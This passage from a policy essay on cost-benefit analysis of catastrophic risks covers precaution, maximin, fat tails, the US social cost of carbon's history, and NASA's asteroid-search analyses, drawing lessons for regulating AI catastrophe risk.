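Defenders of the precautionary principle reply by narrowing it. Farber (2012) notes in *Uncertainty* that more precise versions cover only harms that are irreversible, catastrophic or impossible to quantify. This helps when only one option risks irreversible harm. But a pause in AI development could also cause irreversible harm if it delays a cure, because people would die of the disease in the meantime.

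The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use maximin only if three conditions hold:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the worst outcome is unacceptable;
- the people choosing care little about what they give up to avoid it.

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. An AI catastrophe may meet the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on the policy. Requiring developers to test their models would sacrifice little, whereas Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. The limited principle is therefore a much better argument for inexpensive rules than for a long pause. Sunstein objects that the third condition makes the principle almost trivial, since everyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost next to nothing.

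Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can decide which threats are realistic without using probabilities, and that an agency with probabilities might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. Officials do need to judge that a threat's probability is below some level before dismissing it as unrealistic, but that judgment can be far rougher than the estimate a cost-benefit analysis needs. For example, an official might be sure that a risk exceeds one in a million without knowing whether it is 0.1% or 10%.

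Sunstein (2020) writes in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy". A society that spent heavily on preventing each of twenty catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left to prevent a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. But in the 2024 article, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

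### Farber's method for agencies

Farber wants agencies to weigh the best case as well as the worst. His "α-precautionary principle" uses a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic the decision maker is:

cost of a policy = α × harm in the worst case + (1 − α) × harm in the best case

Officials would have to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and decide how much weight to give each. Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these judgments better than a technical probability distribution. OMB could set standard values of α and ask agencies to explain departures from them.

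In Farber's climate example, the worst case is a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best case is a gain of $1 trillion. Even an optimist who gives the worst case a weight (α) of only 0.01 would put the cost of doing nothing at about $9 trillion. Farber recommends less caution about nanotechnology, whose best case includes great benefits that strict regulation would sacrifice. AI resembles nanotechnology in this respect, though its worst case may be as bad as climate change's.

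The agency can apply the formula to the separate scenarios in the table or to whole models, each with its own expected harm, and this choice affects whether the testing rule passes. If it uses the scenarios, the rule is $20 billion worse whatever the value of α, because its best and worst results both include the cost of testing. If it uses the two models' expected values, the rule is $19 billion worse in the better case and $80 billion better in the worse case, so it passes when α is above about 0.19.

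In this example, α has the same effect as a 19% probability that the high set of estimates is right. Farber presents α as an attitude to uncertainty, not a belief about the facts, and an official may find it easier to defend as a policy choice. But the agency would still have to explain why it chose an α of 0.3 rather than 0.1.

Farber's proposed wording for Circular A-4, published on Legal Planet, is less prescriptive. An agency that can't confidently quantify the likelihood of an outcome would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule and describe how it designed its scenarios. It could use α, look for a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures (robust decision making), or adopt a safe minimum standard, a level of protection that the government maintains unless the cost is unacceptable. Farber also reminds agencies to check the law behind the rule,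 because some statutes require an "adequate margin of safety". These requirements would make it harder for an agency to leave a catastrophe out of its analysis just because nobody can quantify its likelihood, though the agency would still have to decide which policy to choose.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value can fail even if an agency has probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only five times less likely. The $1 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion loss adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion loss adds $40 billion, and so on without end. The total is $70 billion if the analyst stops at $100 trillion and $310 billion at $10,000 trillion. If each tenfold increase made the loss twenty times less likely, the total would never exceed $20 billion.

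The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a similar problem can arise from ordinary economic assumptions. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the result the "dismal theorem". It has three parts:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. With a standard utility function and risk aversion of 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. Its value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
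2. Analysts don't know how widely future outcomes could vary, and must estimate this from limited data that include few or no disasters. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns a bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.
3. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The average value of a dollar in the future is then infinite.

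Taken literally, this means that society should spend nearly all its income to reduce the danger even slightly. The infinity disappears if the analyst limits how bad things can get, for instance by valuing human extinction at a finite sum. Weitzman does this with a value for civilization, analogous to the value of a statistical life. If this value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the lowest possible consumption is about 1% of today's. If it is 1,000 times, the lowest is about 0.1%, and an extra dollar in the worst case is worth about a hundred times as much as with the lower figure. Weitzman thinks nobody could estimate this value to better than a factor of ten.

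Agencies that value each death at $10 million already limit how large a loss from deaths can be, so their expected losses are always finite. But the limit for human extinction is $3.4 quadrillion if they count only Americans, about $80 quadrillion if they count everyone alive, and higher if they also count future generations. If extinction accounts for most of the expected loss, whom they count can affect the total as much as the probability does.

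Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for future warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The table applies his formulas, with risk aversion of 2, to show the average value of an extra dollar when that value stops rising at different temperatures. The value is 1 if there is no warming.

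| Value stops rising at | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| No limit | Infinite | 13 |

With a limit at 5°C, protection is worth more under the thin-tailed distribution, which gives moderately bad outcomes a higher probability. Pindyck also points out that money spent on avoiding one catastrophe can't be spent on avoiding another. If a country would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of twelve catastrophes, paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of GDP, so it has to pay less for each.

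William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, questions whether Weitzman's assumptions hold in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, with no limit on losses, society would pay this however small the chance of impact, but real societies don't treat remote dangers this way. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that very large falls were too rare to make the expected loss infinite. These data are weak evidence about AI, because wars and depressions in individual countries reveal little about a disaster that could kill everyone.

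Nordhaus's other objection is more useful to a regulator. The theorem describes the total danger without considering any policy, but an agency needs to compare the world with and without a rule. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect the choice. Similarly, in the earlier example, the catastrophe that testing would miss adds the same loss to both policies.

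Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that Nordhaus's climate models used the same kind of utility function, and that their results also depended on untested assumptions about extreme warming. By the time of *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), Weitzman was calling the infinite result "absurd" and treating the theorem as a warning not to ignore extreme outcomes. The two economists are closer than their original dispute suggests, since both think that analysts should examine the tail but that society should not spend everything on preventing extreme outcomes.

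### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A finite limit still allows a very unlikely disaster to dominate a decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Phillips-Robins takes an example from the judge Richard Posner, who put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. Some scientists had suggested that a particle accelerator might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. At Posner's minimum, a one-in-a-million chance of this would mean an expected loss of $600 million, and with a high enough value for extinction, almost any chance would justify banning the accelerator.

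It is hard to reject fanaticism without rejecting something sensible. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. After enough such steps, they would have given up a near-certain benefit for a minute chance of an enormous one. Anyone who rejects that result has to explain which step was wrong.

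AI rules can raise this problem even if the baseline risk is not tiny. If the ten-year risk of extinction is 1% and a rule removes a thousandth of that risk, the agency is paying for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which it cannot observe.

One remedy is to discount speculative estimates. Suppose the net benefits of past rules averaged $1 billion and typically differed from that average by $5 billion. An analyst claims that a new rule is worth $100 billion, with a typical error of $100 billion. If the past net benefits and the analyst's error both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is about $1.25 billion. If the claim is $1 trillion, with a typical error of $1 trillion, the combined estimate falls to about $1.02 billion. The larger claim raises the combined estimate less because it is less reliable, which Phillips-Robins says can happen in some models.

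The result depends on the bell curve for past rules, which makes a $100 billion benefit practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Phillips-Robins notes that deaths from pandemics follow a fat-tailed pattern, in which the few worst pandemics account for most of the deaths. If the benefits of safety rules follow a similar pattern, the discount should be much smaller, and an agency that used the bell curve would be dismissing the disasters its rule was meant to prevent.

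Phillips-Robins therefore also asks for a qualitative case. His proposed amendment to Circular A-4 would have agencies quantify extreme risks and add a detailed explanation whenever the result relied on very low probabilities of huge costs or benefits. An agency proposing AI tests would have to explain how a dangerous model might cause a catastrophe, why the tests would detect the danger and who would then stop the release. Requiring this explanation would expose a rule supported only by the size of the possible loss, but it wouldn't establish how likely the catastrophe is.

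Nordhaus suggests a numerical check that an agency could add. In his example, a planner decides how far from a fault line to allow building, first considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then lowering the cutoff to 0.1% and 0.01%. If the safe distance stops changing, the planner can ignore rarer earthquakes. An agency could similarly calculate the net benefit of an AI rule for disasters that kill up to a million people, then up to 340 million, then everyone. The case for a rule that has a positive net benefit at the first step doesn't depend on extinction, but officials should know before approving a rule if its net benefit is positive only at the last step.

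## How climate panel ranges became the US social cost of carbon

US agencies have already used an official scientific panel's range to estimate the social cost of carbon for cost-benefit analysis. The range is for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the number of tons a rule would prevent. At $21 a ton, a rule that cut emissions by 10 million tons a year would have an annual climate benefit of $210 million.

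At first, each agency picked its own figure. In one fuel-economy rule, the Transportation Department used $2 a ton for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. In a separate proposal, it used $7. In 2009, the Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, made up of twelve agencies and White House offices, to agree on common values. The group's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains its method.

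### What the IPCC said in 2007

The working group started from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published climate research. IPCC (2007) concluded that climate sensitivity was "likely" (a probability above 66%) to be between 2°C and 4.5°C, with a most likely value of about 3°C, and "very likely" (a probability above 90%) to be above 1.5°C. The panel could not exclude values well above 4.5°C.

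The IPCC had many studies that gave a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity, but it did not combine them into a single distribution. It wrote that there was no well-established formal way to do this when the studies made different assumptions. Most of the studies ignored possible errors in the structure of their models, so they probably understated the uncertainty. But several largely independent kinds of evidence pointed to similar values, which was a reason for more confidence than any one study could give.

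The economists needed a full distribution, so they had to fill in what the panel had left out.

### Fitting the Roe–Baker distribution

After consulting several lead authors of the IPCC chapter, the working group set three conditions for its distribution:

- the median is 3°C;
- there is a two-thirds probability that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 4.5°C;
- there is no chance that it is below 0°C or above 10°C.

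Four standard curves could meet these conditions. The group chose one that the scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had published in 2007, because it was the only one derived from a theory of how the climate responds. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks add to this. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. If f is the strength of all the feedbacks together:

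climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

Roe and Baker assumed that the feedback strength, f, follows a bell curve. An f of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming, 0.4 gives 2°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. An increase in f therefore raises warming more than an equal decrease lowers it, so the distribution of warming has a long upper tail.

Each condition involved a choice that the IPCC had not made. A "most likely" value is the mode, or peak, of a distribution, but the working group treated it as the median, which has half the probability on each side. With the median at 3°C, there is a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7.1°C. That threshold would have been 5.6°C if the group had set the mean to 3°C, and 8.6°C if it had set the mode to 3°C. The group preferred the median partly because the result was closest to earlier studies.

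The group also read "likely" as a probability of exactly two-thirds, about the lowest the word allows. The IPCC had not said how to divide the remaining third between values below and above the range. The fitted curve puts about an eighth of the total probability below 2°C and about a fifth above 4.5°C. It gives only a 1.3% chance of a value below 1.5°C, although the IPCC's wording allowed almost 10%.

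Without the cutoff at 10°C, the fitted curve would put about 8% of the probability above that value. The IPCC had cut off the curves in its own chart at 10°C "for consistency", but had not ruled out higher values.

### Why a best estimate was not enough

The working group could not use only the best estimate of 3°C, because damage rises faster than temperature. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming, and warming is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C. The damage would be either 4 or 16, which averages 10. An analyst who used only the average warming of 3°C would calculate damage of 9 and underestimate the average damage by a tenth.

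The error is larger when the distribution is wider. The table compares the four curves the working group considered. All of them have a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C. The last column shows the average damage if damage equals the square of long-run warming.

| Curve | Chance of less than 1.5°C | Mean | 5% chance of exceeding | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
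| Roe–Baker | 1.3% | 3.50°C | 7.14°C | About 15 |
| Log-normal | 5.0% | 3.28°C | 5.97°C | About 13 |
| Gamma | 7.0% | 3.19°C | 5.59°C | About 12 |
| Weibull | 10.2% | 3.07°C | 5.17°C | About 11 |

The same range and best estimate can thus give an average damage anywhere from 11 to 15. Raising the Roe–Baker cutoff from 10°C to 20°C would increase the average to about 22, and removing the cutoff would make it infinite, a problem similar to that behind Weitzman's dismal theorem. The social cost of carbon is less sensitive to the cutoff than these averages are, because very high warming would take centuries to arrive and discounting reduces the weight of distant harm.

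The probability of an AI catastrophe enters a cost-benefit analysis more simply. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and an agency thinks its yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000. The expected loss is then either $10 billion or $30 billion a year, which averages to $20 billion. A probability of 2 in 1,000 gives the same expected loss. For a yes-or-no event with a fixed loss, a risk-neutral agency therefore needs only the mean probability, not the spread around it.

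The agency needs the mean risk, which might differ from a panel's "most likely" value. To evaluate a rule, it also needs the mean risk reduction, which isn't always the average risk multiplied by the average share removed. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000, and testing removes a tenth of it in the first case but none in the second, the mean reduction is 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 10,000.

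### From degrees to dollars

To convert warming into money, the working group used three models that combine a simple picture of the climate with one of the world economy. They were DICE, built by William Nordhaus, PAGE, built by Chris Hope, and FUND, built by Richard Tol. For each model, the calculation had four steps:

1. Project emissions, warming and economic damage up to the year 2300.
2. Add a small amount of carbon dioxide in one year and run the model again.
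3. Subtract the first set of yearly damages from the second.
4. Discount the difference back to the year of the emission and divide by the number of tons added.

The group ran each model 10,000 times for each of five scenarios of population, income and emissions, drawing climate sensitivity from the Roe–Baker curve. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but found too little evidence to do so rigorously, and weighted them equally, which treats each as having a one-in-five chance. It also gave the three models equal weight.

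The models' estimates differed widely. At a 3% discount rate, the average cost of a ton emitted in 2010 was about $30 in PAGE, $28 in DICE and $6 in FUND. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, while in PAGE it can rise more slowly or more quickly. In FUND, people adapt well, especially as they get richer, and extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. At a 5% rate, FUND's average cost was below zero in all five scenarios, so an extra ton did slightly more good than harm.

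The models' treatment of catastrophe is especially relevant to AI. FUND left it out. DICE included a 4% chance of an economic catastrophe at 2.5°C of warming, based on an expert survey Nordhaus published in 1994, while in PAGE the chance at that temperature was near zero. The working group warned that the modelers had estimated damages for moderate warming and extended those estimates to much higher temperatures by assumption. The group had a range for warming from physical science, but the probability and cost of a catastrophe depended on the modelers' judgment.

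The group published four values for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. The last column applies them to a rule that prevents 10 million tons of emissions.

| Discount rate | Result used | Cost per ton | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average | $5 | $50 million |
| 3% | Average | $21 | $210 million |
| 2.5% | Average | $35 | $350 million |
| 3% | 95th percentile | $65 | $650 million |

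If the rule cost $300 million and had no other benefits, it would pass a cost-benefit test only with the last two values. The group called $21 its central value but urged agencies to consider the full range.

Only 5% of the simulated results at a 3% discount rate were higher than $65. The group included this figure to represent worse-than-expected damage, and because people might pay extra to avoid a small chance of disaster. It left this risk aversion out of its averages because agencies are generally supposed to assume risk neutrality under Circular A-4. The $65 figure isn't an expected value, and the group published no equally unlikely low value beside it. An agency that relied on it alone would have been doing something close to the worst-case analysis that OMB discourages.

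The four values count harm worldwide. The group argued that US emissions do damage everywhere and that the United States can't solve the problem alone. For agencies that wanted a domestic figure, it suggested 7% to 23% of the global one, or about $1.50 to $5 instead of $21. It called this range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative".

### When the IPCC changed its range

In May 2013, the working group updated its values with newer versions of the three models. The central figure for a ton emitted in 2015 had been $24. After this update and some later corrections, it was $36, according to Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon*. The group did not change its discount rates, scenarios or distribution for climate sensitivity, so the increase came from the economic models.

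Later that year, the IPCC widened its likely range to 1.5–4.5°C and, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values, declined to give a best estimate. These changes undercut two of the working group's three conditions. The median of 3°C no longer had an IPCC "most likely" value to support it, and the lower end of the range had fallen.

| IPCC report | Likely range | Best estimate | Distribution in US analyses |
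|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C | Roe–Baker, median 3°C (from 2010) |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Roe–Baker, unchanged |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | New climate model, median 2.95°C (from 2023) |

Critics of climate regulation thought the group's distribution was too high even before the IPCC's change. The Cato Institute's *What Cost* objected that the May 2013 update had not changed the climate sensitivity values despite newer research. *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (Curry 2016) called the group's values "indefensible". Once a panel's range helps set a dollar figure, people who would pay for regulation have a reason to press for a lower range, and supporters of regulation for a higher one.

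The working group asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, whether it should revise the distribution. In a 2016 interim report, their committee advised against a quick update, concluding that changing one parameter in the existing models would bring too little benefit to justify it. The committee suggested giving all the models a common climate component that matched current science. It also asked the working group to treat low and high results symmetrically, because the group had published the 95th percentile but no corresponding low percentile.

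The National Academies' final report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), proposed rebuilding the whole method. According to EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the committee wanted separate modules for population and emissions, climate, damage, and discounting, so that specialists could review and update each one. It recommended expert elicitation for future emissions, a simple climate model such as FaIR, and discount rates linked to economic growth. It also suggested updates about every five years.

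### EPA's 2023 method

EPA followed most of this advice in 2023. It used a version of the FaIR climate model calibrated to the IPCC's 2021 report, which had narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to between 2.5°C and 4°C. The 95th percentile of climate sensitivity fell from 7.1°C to 5.0°C, and the mean fell from 3.5°C to about 3.2°C. If damage equals the square of long-run warming, average damage falls from about 15 to about 11.

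However, EPA's central estimate of the social cost of carbon for a ton emitted in 2020 rose to $190, in 2020 dollars, from the working group's $51. One scientific reason is that temperatures rise sooner after an emission in FaIR than in the old models, so discounting reduces the resulting damage less. EPA also replaced the old damage estimates with the average of three newer ones and allowed for people's aversion to risk.

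Lower discount rates were the biggest reason the central value rose from $51 to $190. The working group's estimate was $51 at a 3% rate and $76 at 2.5%. EPA used starting rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, which gave values of $120, $190 and $340. Lower rates therefore multiplied the central value by about 2.4 (from $51 to $76, and from $120 to $190), and all the other changes multiplied it by about 1.6 (from $76 to $120). This split is approximate because EPA's rates change over time and the working group's did not.

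EPA said that even $190 was probably too low. Its models left out most damage from extreme weather, as well as sudden harm from tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The new figure used better climate science than the old one but still left out much of the potential for catastrophe.

### Discounting, borders and climate science

The table shows how much individual choices have changed the figure. The rows use dollars of different years, so readers should compare the ratios.

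| Choice | Change in cost per ton | Ratio of higher to lower |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2.5% instead of 5% (2010) | $5 to $35 | About 7 |
| US harm instead of global harm (2010) | $21 to between $1.50 and $5 | About 4 to 14 |
| PAGE instead of FUND (2010) | $6 to $30 | About 5 |
| Newer versions of the economic models (2013) | $24 to $36 | 1.5 |
| All changes except the discount rate (2023) | $76 to $120 | About 1.6 |
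| Starting discount rate of 1.5% instead of 2.5% (2023) | $120 to $340 | About 2.8 |

No row isolates the effect of climate sensitivity, but it must have been modest by comparison. The IPCC's 2013 report did not change the published values, and its 2021 report lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming while the social cost of carbon nearly quadrupled. The largest changes came from decisions about how much to value people in the future and people abroad, which a scientific panel can't settle.

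Regulators with an official probability of AI catastrophe would also have to make these choices. One is whether to count deaths abroad, and counting them can multiply the value of preventing a worldwide disaster by about 24.

### Changes of government

Presidents have changed the figure by changing these choices. In March 2017, President Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its documents and told agencies to follow the 2003 Circular A-4. EPA then tried to count only harm within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. This lowered the figure for 2020 to about $7 at 3% and $1 at 7%. EPA kept the same models and climate sensitivity distribution.

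On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden re-established the group. A month later, it temporarily restored its earlier global values, adjusted for inflation. EPA published its own estimates before the group finished a full update, and first used them in a December 2023 rule on oil and gas sites. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) calculates that EPA's $190 estimate was 273% above the group's 2021 figure and more than 2,000% above the Trump administration's.

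President Trump disbanded the group again in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that members of Congress disagree about whether agencies should use the figure at all. Congress has never set the figure's value by law, so each new president can change it by executive order.

The first Trump administration had kept a low social cost of carbon, and the second went further. On May 5, 2025, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. Under the guidance, an agency should not put a dollar value on emissions even when a court decision obliges it to estimate the tons emitted. Clark expected cases requiring a dollar value to be "few to none".

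### False precision or an implied zero

Clark's main reason was false precision. He wrote that dollar figures for climate damage would "simply mislead the American public" because agencies would weigh them against costs that are much better known. He listed eight sources of uncertainty, including whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which the IPCC considers settled. Most of the others, such as economic growth, new technology and discount rates, are real difficulties that the working group had discussed in 2010.

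Pindyck had made a more careful version of this charge in 2013, arguing that models like DICE, PAGE and FUND give an illusion of knowledge and precision. Modelers choose the equations linking warming to damage with almost no theory or data to support them, and the models provide little information about the chance of a catastrophe, which may matter most. Pindyck thought analysts would do better to make rough, open judgments about how likely and how costly a catastrophe might be. He did not conclude that governments should ignore climate change.

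When OMB invited comments on the social cost of carbon, several critics quoted Pindyck. One described the damage equations in PAGE and FUND as "equally arbitrary" to those in DICE. In its *Response to Comments* (2015), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon defended the three models as the most widely used and cited of their kind. It also pointed out that without a figure, an agency can describe the effect of emissions in words but cannot include it in the total of costs and benefits.

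Suppose a rule costs $300 million, saves drivers $200 million in fuel and prevents 10 million tons of emissions. If the agency leaves out the emissions, its table shows a net loss of $100 million. If it values them at $21 a ton, the table shows a net gain of $110 million. Officials who read only the first total would treat the harm from emissions as zero, which is a more precise claim than $21 and harder to defend.

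Pindyck's criticism is strong against a central value reported alone, since the 2010 models' estimates ranged from $6 to $30 even at the same discount rate. It is weaker against a published range that explains each end. The defenders are right that leaving out the number can make officials ignore the harm, but this doesn't make any particular number accurate. An agency could answer much of both objections by reporting the net benefit at several values, along with the cost per ton at which the rule breaks even, which is $10 in this example.

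### The law in 2026

The defenders' argument relies on *Center for Biological Diversity*, a 2008 fuel-economy decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". After that decision, EPA began to include the social cost of carbon regularly in its analyses. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the use of a global figure in an efficiency standard.

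Clark replies that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to quantify emissions or put a price on them. If an appeals court has read a statute to require it, he says, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

No later White House guidance appears to have replaced Clark's memorandum, so an agency writing a rule in 2026 is instructed not to put a dollar value on the rule's emissions. Opponents can still challenge the rule as arbitrary. In the Ninth Circuit, the agency would have to explain why uncertainty now justifies leaving out a value when the court rejected a similar argument in 2008. It could reply that it openly declined to give a number instead of entering zero. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and the *Zero Zone* ruling allows agencies to use a global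 figure but doesn't require it.

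## How asteroid impact probabilities have justified planetary defense spending

Catastrophic asteroid impacts are rare, but astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth. NASA can therefore multiply the probability of an impact by the loss it would cause and compare the result with the cost of protection. Its analyses have favored a bigger search for dangerous asteroids since 2003, but most of the money came many years later.

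### How scientists estimate impact rates

Craters show how often large objects have hit in the past. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), Earth has only about 170 established craters, because water and the movement of continental plates have erased most of the record. The Moon has kept far more of its craters. By dating lunar material, scientists have shown that impacts are much less frequent now than in the solar system's first 700 million years.

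Astronomers estimate the current rate of impacts by using telescopes to search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. They estimate how many objects they have missed by measuring how often they find the same ones again. If 90% of the asteroids of a certain size that a telescope detects are already cataloged, the catalog is roughly 90% complete for that size, after a correction for objects that are hard to see.

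Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, use the orbits to calculate that an average near-Earth object hits the Earth once in 600 million years. Dividing this interval by the number of objects gives the average time between impacts.

| Diameter | Estimated number at least this large | Average time between impacts |
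|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 600 million | 1 year |
| 20 m | 5.2 million | 115 years |
| 50 m | 230,000 | 2,600 years |
| 140 m | 25,000 | 24,000 years |
| 1 km | 934 | 645,000 years |
| 8 km | 6 | 100 million years |

Other evidence supports the table's estimates for the smallest and largest asteroids. Fireballs from objects about 3 meters wide appear roughly once a year, and an asteroid about 10 kilometers wide probably killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The estimates for mid-sized asteroids are less certain, because astronomers have found only a small share of them.

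### Posner's calculation

In the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the judge Richard Posner used an impact rate to put a price on the danger. Walsh, in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, sets out the calculation:

1. An asteroid big enough to kill 1.5 billion people has a 1 in 250,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, according to a British government task force.
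2. At $2 million per life, 1.5 billion deaths are a loss of $3 quadrillion.
3. The expected loss is $3 quadrillion ÷ 250,000, or $12 billion a year.

Posner's $2 million per life is an average for the whole world, where most people are poorer than Americans and would pay less to reduce a risk. At the $10 million US agencies use, the expected loss would be $60 billion a year. If an agency counted only American deaths, about 4% of the total, the loss would be about $2.5 billion a year.

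The United States was spending far less than any of these amounts. In 2010, the National Research Council put the search budget at about $4 million a year and the budget for research on stopping an asteroid at less than $1 million. By 2017, the budget was $50 million, which Walsh considers much too low compared with a $12 billion expected loss. For 2024, NASA requested about $250 million for planetary defense, most of it to build one telescope.

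A $50 million program would pay for itself if it reduced the $12 billion loss by about 0.4%, but Posner's calculation doesn't show whether any program would achieve that reduction.

Posner's estimate also uses the long-run impact rate, which overstates the danger today. By 2017, surveys had found about 94% of the asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If only the other 6% pose a threat, the expected loss falls to about $720 million a year.

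### NASA's analyses of 2003 and 2017

NASA has twice asked a team of specialists whether a larger search for asteroids would be worth its cost. The *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) and the 2017 update by Stokes and colleagues compared ground-based telescopes with space-based ones. They estimated how many casualties undiscovered asteroids would cause in an average year, and how much each search would reduce that number.

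| | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties a year without a new search | 300 | 180 |
| With a new search | Under 30 | Under 80 |
| Value of a statistical life, worldwide | $1.6 million | $2.08 million |
| Cost of a suitable search | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |
| Recommended size limit | 140 m | 140 m |

Both teams recommended finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects more than 140 meters wide. This would remove about 90% of the risk from asteroids under a kilometer, and the same search would also find most of the larger ones not yet found. Smaller asteroids hit more often but do less damage, and rocky ones under about 50 meters mostly break up in the atmosphere.

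The 2017 team valued the remaining risk at $757 million a year. Based on past natural disasters, it added $1.77 million of property damage for each death. With that damage included, 180 deaths would come to $693 million, and the other $64 million is presumably for injuries. The total is close to the adjusted version of Posner's figure, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations use different death tolls and values.

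Even with a known impact rate, the expected loss depended on the damage model. The 2003 estimate attributed 53% of expected casualties, or about 160 a year, to tsunamis, though the team used these "casualties" partly to stand for property damage. With better models of impact damage, the 2017 team reduced the tsunami share to about 1%, or 2 a year. The share from global climate effects of large impacts rose from 30% to 95%.

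A search was still justified after these changes. In NASA's 2003 analysis, every option paid for itself within a year under the middle and high estimates of the hazard, and within about three years under the low one. NASA could therefore decide whether to search without an exact expected loss, though it needed one to choose among the options. The table shows three of the 2017 options and the existing telescopes.

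| Option | Cost | Benefit in first five years | Benefit ÷ cost | Risk from smaller asteroids removed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing telescopes | No new cost | $332 million | – | 61% |
| 2 m telescope on the ground | About $82 million | $1.46 billion | 17.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 m infrared telescope in space | $766 million | $2.52 billion | 3.3 | 87% |
| 1 m infrared telescope in space | $1.23 billion | $2.53 billion | 2.1 | 90% |

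The ground telescope has the best benefit-cost ratio but would miss the 90% target by a wide margin. The small space telescope costs about $680 million more and brings about $1.07 billion more in benefits, so the extra money is well spent. Doubling its diameter costs another $460 million and adds almost no benefit in the first five years.

Counting only Americans would make the decision much closer. They account for 7 or 8 of the 180 casualties a year, worth about $78 million at the US value of $10.4 million per life. The small space telescope costs about $77 million a year over ten years, so it would barely break even in that time even if it removed the whole risk. It would do better over a longer period, because the catalog stays useful after the telescope stops working.

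A search that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money. If the $766 million telescope prevented 100 deaths a year for a century, it would cost about $77,000 per life saved. Boslough (2019) notes that European rescues of migrants at sea saved lives for about $1,000 each, and cites an older argument that 25-cent antibiotics could prevent most of the 3.6 million yearly deaths from pneumonia.

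### How a search changes the probability

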